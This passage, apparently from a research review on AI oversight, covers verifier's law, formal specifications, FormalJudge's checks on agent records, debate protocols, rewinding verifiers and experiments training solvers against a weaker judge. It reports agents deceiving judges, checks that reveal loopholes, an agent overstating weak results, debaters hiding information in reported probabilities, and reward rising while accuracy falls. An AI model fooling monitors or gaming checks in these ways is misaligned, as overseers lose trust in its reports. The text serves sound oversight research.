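2. Speed: verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: it is possible to verify many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
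5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

One of his examples, which AlphaEvolve worked on, meets all five. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Everyone agrees that smaller is better. A program checks that each small hexagon lies inside the large one and that none of the 55 pairs overlap. Each check takes a fraction of a second, and many computers can check different arrangements at once. Only rounding can make the result wrong. The side length of the large hexagon gives every arrangement a score, so even an attempt that sets no record shows whether the search is getting closer.

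Wei also mentions a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but years to test for whether it is good for people. This example does badly on every condition. People may agree that fewer heart attacks are better and still disagree about how large a reduction would justify such a restrictive diet. Each trial needs many volunteers, so researchers can't run a million trials in parallel.

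The results of a trial are noisy too. Suppose the diet cuts the risk of a heart attack over five years from 5% to 4%. If 1,000 people follow it and 1,000 eat as usual, there would be, on average, 40 heart attacks in the first group and 50 in the second. But in about 15% of such trials, the dieters would have at least as many heart attacks as the others by chance. Ranking several good diets would take even bigger trials, because the differences between them would be smaller.

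People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a thorough set of tests saves people from reading code line by line.

Wei derives "verifier's law" from his five conditions. It is the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. AI's record since then fits the law well, though nobody has measured whether the relationship is "proportional", as he claims.

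The law is about how quickly a model improves, not when to believe its answers, and a check can be good for training but bad for establishing trust, or the reverse. Comparator took five hours to check the shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At that speed, one machine would need about 570 years to check a million attempts, so the check would be far too slow to use as a source of reward. But people who wanted to know whether to trust the proof had to run the check only once.

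A poor check can be good enough for training. If a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, the errors mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts and the model still improves. But this averaging doesn't help someone who relies on a single answer. If half of the model's answers are wrong, a tenth of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. The share may be much higher if the grader's errors aren't random, because training rewards whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

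### Software

Programs are mathematical objects, so software is the most natural place to extend proof checking. CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct, shows roughly how much people would still have to check. According to Donaldson, about 6,000 of its 42,000 lines are the compiler itself, 32,000 are the proof, and 4,000 define what programs mean in the languages involved. A kernel checks the proof, but people have to check the definitions. "Correct" here means that the translated program does what the C program means, so a mistake in the definition of C would undermine the guarantee. People were using C long before anyone wrote this definition, so, unlike the definition of an odd number, it can fail to match what people already meant.

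It is even easier to leave something out of a specification. Here is a "sorting" function in Lean, with a proof that its output is always in order:

```
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Even then, a program that meets both requirements could run for far too long or leak the list to a third party. Mathematicians don't have this problem, because theorems have no running time or side effects.

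Comparing a program with its specification catches many mistakes. Donaldson recalls an undergraduate course in which a tool found a run of a protocol that broke its specification, which meant there was a bug "in one or the other". But comparison can't reveal a mistake that the program and specification share. This is a particular danger if one AI model misreads a request and then writes both. Donaldson also disagrees with Anthony Hall's old claim that specifications need only mathematics that any practising engineer should know, and has found writing them harder than that.

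Specifications and proofs also have to be updated when the software changes. When the developers of seL4 added a single feature, reverifying the system took about a person-year. DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted this problem in a 1979 paper. They wrote that a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that never changed, but that real programs change all the time.

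AI should make the proofs much easier to produce. Donaldson calls the best models of late 2025 a step change in formal proof, and his new project, Keystone, uses AI to build verified software for running language models. But when a program changes, someone still has to decide whether the old requirements suit it.

Some tools, such as Dafny, hand much of the proof to a solver. Renaming a variable may then cause a proof that used to work to fail or time out, and Donaldson cites engineers at Amazon whose releases were delayed by such problems. These failures waste time but don't let bad code through.

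Around 2014 Donaldson turned from proofs to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it goes wrong. Fuzzing finds real bugs in software with millions of lines of code, but it doesn't guarantee that none are left. A bug that affects one input in a million has a 37% chance of going undetected in a million random tests. If only one particular 64-bit number triggers a bug, testing every possibility at a million a second would take over 500,000 years. Accidental bugs are rarely this hard to find, but a hostile model could deliberately choose such a number as the trigger.

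Testers also have to know what the right output is, a difficulty specialists call the oracle problem. Anyone can recognize a crash, but it may be hard to tell whether a graphics program has drawn a shadow slightly wrong. Donaldson sees the oracle problem as a link between fuzzing and formal methods. Both require an independent account of what the program should do.

### Physical systems

A guarantee about what happens outside the computer needs a world model as well as a program and a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues' Guaranteed Safe AI framework has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A proof checker can check only the verifier's work, and the other two parts differ in how far people can check them.

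For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model might include the rule that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 30 to 50 milligrams per decilitre. The safety specification might require that blood sugar never fall below 70. If it is now 200, a dose of d units is certain to be safe as long as 200 − 50d ≥ 70, so d can be at most 2.6. The verifier proves that the system never gives more than this, and a kernel can check the proof.

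Measuring the patient's blood sugar can reveal errors in the world model. If exercise increases the effect of insulin to 60 per unit, a dose of 2.6 units takes blood sugar down to 44, which is dangerously low. A sensor would show this, and the engineers could then widen the range in the model. But measurements can only reveal mistakes in conditions that someone has tried, and here finding the mistake puts the patient in danger. For a threat like an engineered virus, which was among Dickson's main objections, nobody could run the equivalent experiment.

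The safety specification has no comparable check. A sensor can show that blood sugar fell to 68, but not that 70 was the right limit, or that the limit should be the same for a child and an athlete. Doctors can study what happened to earlier patients, but they must still decide how to weigh a small risk of fainting against a small risk of long-term damage. The three parts of the framework therefore belong in different rows of the table. The proof is as checkable as mathematics, the world model is an empirical prediction, and the specification is partly an open-ended judgment.

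### The conduct of AI agents

AI agents book travel, move money and edit code. The usual way to supervise them is to have another language model read a record of what they did and decide whether it was acceptable. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to replace part of that judgment with proof. Their system, FormalJudge, works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the user's request, including rules that the user left unstated, into small factual questions about the record.
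2. An ordinary program reads off facts that the record gives in a fixed format, such as prices and dates. The language model answers the remaining questions, each time looking only at the relevant part of the record.
3. The system writes the rules in Dafny, as logical conditions on those facts.
4. A solver decides whether all the conditions hold.

In one FormalJudge example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on an $800 budget and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, so FormalJudge correctly rejects the booking.

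However, the formal rule in this example requires only that the check-in date is no earlier than the arrival date. A hotel stay starting on 20 March would also pass, even though the traveller would have no hotel for four nights. The user's sentence meant that the two dates should be the same, but the solver cannot detect that the rule is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on records from seven agents, using three sets of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, the average accuracy across the agents was:

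| Judge | Safe behaviour | Users' requirements | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| Language model that writes checks in Python | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| FormalJudge | 76% | 75% | 94% |

The reported average improvement is 16.6%, slightly less than these figures imply. But "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Each model assessed every record three times, and the panel settled the answer by majority vote. If the same trick misled all three models, a judge that was also misled by it would be counted as correct.

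It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from formal proof. Zhou and colleagues argue that a Python script tests only particular cases, whereas a proof covers every possible input. That is an advantage for a program that many people will use, but here there is only one record to assess. Once the system has established that the trip cost $750 and the budget was $800, either Python or Dafny can confirm that 750 is less than 800. The gain over Python may come mostly from asking the language model several small questions instead of one big one. Splitting up the question would still be useful, but it doesn't mathematically guarantee good behaviour.

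Relying on many small questions has a drawback, because mistakes add up. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the language model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 82% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from the language model, either in breaking down what the user wanted or in reading the record. They acknowledge that formal verification can't fix these errors.

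The most interesting result for scalable oversight is that FormalJudge stayed accurate even with weak judges. The experiments used four sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, as both judges and agents. Ordinary language-model judges were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agent but only 62–71% about the largest, whose deceptions were more convincing. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, even when the smallest model judged the largest. Ignoring an agent's explanations and looking at what it did seems to help a great deal. But a language model still reads parts of the record, so an agent that could forge a convincing record might avoid detection.

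Zhou and colleagues also gave the Dafny rules and the list of violations back to the agents and let them try again. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.7% to 99.8% on the safety tasks, while the smallest Qwen model rose from 30.8% to 49.4%. Precise feedback helps an agent correct itself, but it also reveals exactly what the check requires, so an agent trying to book the hotel for 20 March would learn that the check allows it.

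### Research papers that experts grade

Nobody knows how to write a Dafny rule that defines a good research paper. The usual substitute is peer review, which is unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Both figures can be right because each committee rejects most papers. If each accepts 24 out of 100 papers and only 12 of those are the same, they disagree about 24 papers, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepted.

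A developer can exploit this by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the accepted ones. If each of 20 weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 88%.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used better-informed graders. They found two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave an AI agent the main research question from each. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, money for GPUs and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the submissions had spent months on the same questions, and they then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

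They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the authors' own. But it tested its ideas on small datasets it had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

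The agent was instructed to send drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. They raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Lean rejects a proof, the error message identifies a particular gap, and DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus could keep editing until Lean accepted the result. A reviewer's objection that the experiment doesn't answer the question may be just as correct, but it can't be resolved by editing a particular line.

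The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so the scores could be somewhat harsh. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still very few, but each paper took experts days to grade, and few people have spent months on the exact question being tested. That makes the method hard to scale up for evaluation and unworkable as a source of reward. Newer models also still fall short on ordinary professional work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models had tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and none met the group's standard for employees.

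### Deciding what to research

Experts have much less evidence to judge when research has only been proposed than when it is finished. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which matters if AI is to do much of that research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

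When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher initially shared that preference 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Discussion didn't help overall, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only in the comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which were less than a fifth of the total.

Baig and colleagues built their test from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. None of the others did clearly better than guessing, although several are among the strongest models at other work. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, which makes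 the models hard to rank.

Some of Fable 5's errors look more like a misunderstanding than bad judgment. It chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, when guessing would have given nine. Both proposals in each of those 18 pairs responded to the same question, and the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although the researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

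A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The criticism is fair, since the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, about six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A deeper limitation for oversight is that the answer key is based on these researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

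Another way to assess research taste is to compare a model's ideas with what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as people did, but seldom the same concrete approaches. This comparison makes judging taste more like testing a prediction, but it penalizes a model for a good idea that nobody else had. Experts therefore also compared proposals with the published papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals with the most unusual ideas, which suggests that researchers hadn't simply overlooked good ideas. But the experts were still predicting success, since nobody had carried out the proposals.

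A model can also learn taste from past decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on short pitches for management research and found that the models barely beat chance at judging quality. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. Training can therefore work without a checker if there is a long enough record of people's choices. Such a model learns which papers editors accepted, along with any fashions or prejudices that influenced them, and there is no separate answer key for telling those apart from good judgment.

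## Protocols that extend proof checking to human judgment

When only people can judge a piece of work, a capable model can easily produce more of it than they have time to read. Researchers in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. They ask how a weak but trustworthy verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover that may be lying. The kernel reads all of a formal proof, but a verifier that can ask random questions often needs to read much less.

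### Interactive proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition. An interactive proof for some kind of claim has two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε₂, whatever the prover does.

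The two error probabilities, ε₁ and ε₂, must add up to less than 1.

A classic example concerns networks of points and links. The prover claims that two networks are really different, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Take a path, in which 1 links to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, and a star, in which 1 links to 2, 3 and 4. Each round goes like this:

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random and shuffles its labels.
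2. The prover sees the shuffled network and has to say which one it came from.
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

Here the prover can always answer correctly, because only the star has a point with three links. But if the two networks were the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy would not show which one it came from, and even a prover with unlimited computing power would be right only half the time. A false claim therefore passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, about one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty. With thousands of points, the verifier may have no quick way to compare the networks itself, but it can still shuffle the labels easily.

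In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a fast verifier can use this idea to check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take exponentially long to run. However, his method rewrites the computation as algebra, so the verifier needs an exact description of each step, which nobody can give for human judgment.

### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers training a model to draft legal contracts. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

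These protocols treat the person as an oracle, meaning something that answers questions but whose inner workings can't be inspected. Judging a contract, for example, becomes a long computation that consults the oracle at some steps. A model predicts the person's answers from its training. The verifier's questions go to a real person, so those are the only ones that use up human time.

Shamir's theorem fails for computations with an arbitrary oracle. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a person would approve every one. If one clause is bad and the prover denies it, a verifier who asks the person about 100 random clauses has a 1% chance of finding it. Asking the prover cleverer questions doesn't help, because the person's judgments of the other clauses give no information about the bad one. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite a proof that no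 efficient interactive proof with a single prover can handle all computations of this kind. They also quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it works with any oracle.

A second model can solve the problem if it can identify the bad clause and its goal is to expose it. It can point to that clause, and a person then has to read only that one.

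### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models take opposite sides of a question and split it into smaller questions until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

For example, suppose Alice claims that 1,024 expense receipts contain $48,200 of legitimate business spending, and Bob says the total is wrong. Alice must say how much of it is in each half of the pile, perhaps $25,000 and $23,200. The judge confirms that these add up to $48,200, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice splits that half in the same way. After ten splits only one receipt is left, and the judge decides whether the $60 dinner on it was for a client.

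If Alice's total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong at every split, so Bob can always choose a wrong half. If her total is right, she can answer truthfully throughout and Bob will find no error. Either way, the judge reads one receipt instead of 1,024.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle the class of problems covered by Shamir's theorem, and that it still works when the computation consults an oracle. But their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The original proposal assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting.

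### Obfuscated arguments

Bob can win the debate about receipts because he can read them all and find the bad one. In 2020 Beth Barnes described false arguments in which nobody can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains this with prime numbers.

Before September 2026, nobody knew the factors of RSA-896, but the Miller–Rabin test could quickly show that it isn't prime without revealing a factor. Suppose that, at that time, Alice claims it is prime. She splits the range of possible factors in half and says that neither half contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about one half, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses at every split, a single candidate remains after about 450 splits, and the chance that it is the factor is roughly one in 10¹³⁵. If it isn't, the judge confirms that it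 doesn't divide RSA-896, and Alice wins.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she needs no special ability to build such an argument. The judge can't side with Bob merely for saying there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about every true argument. In this example, Bob could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut. Obfuscated arguments also emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments.

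### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) avoids obfuscation by eliminating repeated splitting. Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob can then check every step and point to a bad one, and the judge looks only at that step. To argue that RSA-896 is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to write out up to 10¹³⁵ divisions, which she can't do.

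The guarantee covers any computation of T steps that consults human judgment. An honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. People supply those judgments only during training. After that, users accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

The main assumption is that Alice can produce an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

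People also don't always give the same answer to the same question. One version of the protocol allows for this by having Alice state, at each step, the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob challenges her figure, the verifier estimates the probability from many human judgments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version with its constants. The verifier needs 192d² log 100 judgments, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how strongly the final answer depends on the individual probabilities. For K = 1, that is more than 19 million judgments of a single step. The number is constant, but no one could collect that many judgments. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer.

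Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized the main theorem for this version in Lean. Lean's kernel has therefore checked that the guarantee follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for real models and people.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, returns to splitting claims but requires less of Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the final subclaim. Alice's score rises by the size of Bob's error if she got its direction right and falls by the same amount if she got it wrong. In earlier rounds, she can also score by catching inconsistencies between Bob's old and new estimates.

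Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If a person now judges a subclaim that Alice says Bob has underrated, there is a 90% chance that it is true and she gains 0.1, and a 10% chance that it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

A dishonest Bob could try the same trick on a true argument by giving each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all ten, he can deny it altogether, because his estimates are consistent with exactly one subclaim being false. Alice knows that all ten are true, but she gains only 0.1 by saying so. The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

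Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, the claim that most are favourable has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

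With d levels of splitting, the guarantee has two parts:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable way to split the question, her expected score is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average score to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

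Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. If her only argument is unstable, she can lose even when she is right. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't lead it to accept false claims.

These results are weaker than a kernel's check. They hold on average over many questions, so Alice may still give a false answer to a particular question without being caught. Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, which is a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him.

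The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected the definition in 2026. In the acknowledgments, one of the original authors thanks Lean for rejecting his incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Catching lies by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on it.

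Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore doesn't allow her to rely on such a narrow majority.

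In general, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of splitting. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is one in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises his chance to at least 95% and takes 191 human judgments. Splitting every claim into 99 parts at each level would produce 970,299 small questions, so the repeated debates avoid nearly all the work of answering them.

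This protocol works on every individual question, unlike prover-estimator debate. Each debater's best strategy is also to be honest, whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The protocol still assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable argument and answer its subclaims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. Being right 95% of the time requires Bob and the judge to ask at least 0.9ρᵈ questions between them, or 58 in this example. To do better, researchers would have to know something about how people reach their judgments. Shamir's method uses the code of ordinary computations in this way, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same for people.

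### Questioning one model repeatedly

Debate is least convincing when people don't know whether they can trust any of their models. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover, but only for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. The contract with 10,000 essential clauses isn't robust, but a large majority vote usually is. They suggest making other tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

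The method also works if the oracle has a simple algebraic form. For instance, if a database is encoded as a polynomial, the verifier needs to query it only once. But no one knows how to encode human judgment that way.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make the approach for robust computations much cheaper. They use the fact that people who run a model can save its state and restore it later, leaving it with no memory of what happened in between. Their protocol works roughly like this:

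1. The model works out the answer to every question that the computation would put to a person, along with a record of the computation, but doesn't send any of this to the verifier.
2. The verifier asks for a small part of the record, restores the model to its state at the end of step 1, asks for another part, and so on.
3. From these parts, the verifier checks that the claimed output follows from the model's answers.
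4. The verifier picks a few of those answers at random and asks a person whether they are right.

Rewinding restores the model's state, so a dishonest model cannot adjust its replies to fit earlier questions. Its replies are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the model's answers must also be wrong, and a random sample will probably include at least one of them.

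For ε = 5%, the verifier needs 36 human judgments to keep the chance of accepting a wrong output to at most one third. Running the protocol 13 times, with 468 judgments in all, reduces that chance to less than one in a million. These numbers don't depend on how long the computation is or how capable the model is, and the guarantee requires no unproven cryptographic assumptions.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on majority votes of up to 67 million judgments about handwritten digits, with an image classifier in place of the person. The verifier typically needed about 76 of those judgments. For the largest computations, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

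The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. This is easy to prevent for a model that only answers questions on an isolated computer, but much harder for an agent that can write files or send messages. The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation in advance, including every point at which the computation consults a person. A majority vote has such a description, but few people could write one for deciding whether a contract is wise.

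### Judges who make mistakes

The debate protocols treat the oracle's answers as correct by definition, so a harmful clause counts as acceptable if people would approve it. Majority votes can reduce random errors, but they don't help when most people make the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors among the problems they haven't solved.

Zhang and colleagues start from a different picture, in which the truth doesn't depend on the person and the person may get a check wrong. Their analysis uses two bounds for each check:

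- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so its chance of passing one check is at most 1 − c(1 − q). Over n checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ, whatever the model does. If the model is honest and always answers adequately, a true claim is accepted with probability at least cⁿ.

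One of their examples is a shortcut for checking whether A × B = C, where A, B and C are large matrices (grids of numbers). The person picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C passes the check at most half the time, so q = 1/2.

A person with c = 99% who does five such checks accepts a wrong C at most 3.3% of the time and a correct C at least 95% of the time. With c = 90%, the person needs six checks to keep the chance of accepting a wrong C below 5%, and is then only guaranteed to accept a correct C at least 53% of the time. Extra checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

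Some reviews can't meet both targets. Suppose a person with c = 90% checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule that has 100 of them. The schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks before the chance of accepting a faulty one fell below 5%. By then, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule would be practically zero.

Zhang and colleagues assume values of c for their examples and haven't measured them. Measuring c would be difficult because it has to hold even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the reader. Their simulations, in which one model questioned another about its answers to problems from Humanity's Last Exam without any prescribed checks, suggest why the checks need a known value of q. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32% of wrong initial answers and 25% of right ones got through unchanged. Gemini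 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5, letting through 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones.

### Honest debaters with other aims

A debate can end in the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody intended. A model defending a true claim about a drug might have twenty sound studies to choose from. If it always cites those that one company paid for, the judge may think better of that company, even though every statement was true.

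Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for the version of doubly efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. Her reports need to be accurate only within a small margin, so she can shift them slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question without affecting who wins. This information grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can reveal a lot even if each round reveals almost nothing. Doubling the size of the shifts roughly quadruples the information, until the judge has all of it.

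They propose that Bob also look for shifts that persist over several rounds. This makes the method they studied harder to use but gives the verifier more work, and they don't claim that it closes every such channel. Their model measures how much information the judge receives, not whether it changes the judge's mind. The concern is still reasonable because people, unlike a proof-checking kernel, carry what they read into their next decision.

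### What takes the place of the kernel

These protocols replace a proof assistant's kernel with a person who answers a small number of narrow questions. That person can make mistakes, and the guarantees also depend on how the argument is structured. A kernel will check a 13-million-line proof even though one bad line could ruin it. The stability-based protocols would reject that proof if Alice simply presented it as a list of steps that must all be right, because mathematical proofs are among the least stable arguments.

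Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that future protocols could require debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and to debate only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For the insulin pump, a kernel would check that the dose limit follows from the model of the patient. A debate could settle whether the measurements from thousands of patients support that model, since a few bad readings wouldn't change the answer. Doctors would still have to decide whether 70 is the right lower limit for blood sugar, and if most of them were wrong in the same way, none of these protocols would correct them.

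## What oversight experiments on mathematics have found

The theory of debate describes what happens when both models argue as well as they can. Real models learn to debate through training, which may teach them to fool the judge if that is easier than being right. Experiments on mathematics can detect this because the researchers know the correct answers, which they withhold from the judge and the models.

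### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published the most informative of these experiments in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that never changed. They compared three protocols:

1. Judge alone: the model writes a solution, and its reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept the final answer.
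2. Debate: the same model, acting as a critic, writes a short critique before the judge votes, and earns the share of votes that reject the solution.
3. Debate with a rebuttal: the solver also replies to the critique before the vote.

They also trained a copy with RLVR, using the answer key as the reward, to see roughly how well the model could do.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. To see what was going wrong, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

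MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 630 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.69. Later it accepts 690 of the right ones and 200 of the wrong ones, and the MCC falls to 0.47. The acceptance rate has risen from 69% to 89%, although the solutions are no better. Plain accuracy would be less useful than MCC, because a judge that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time.

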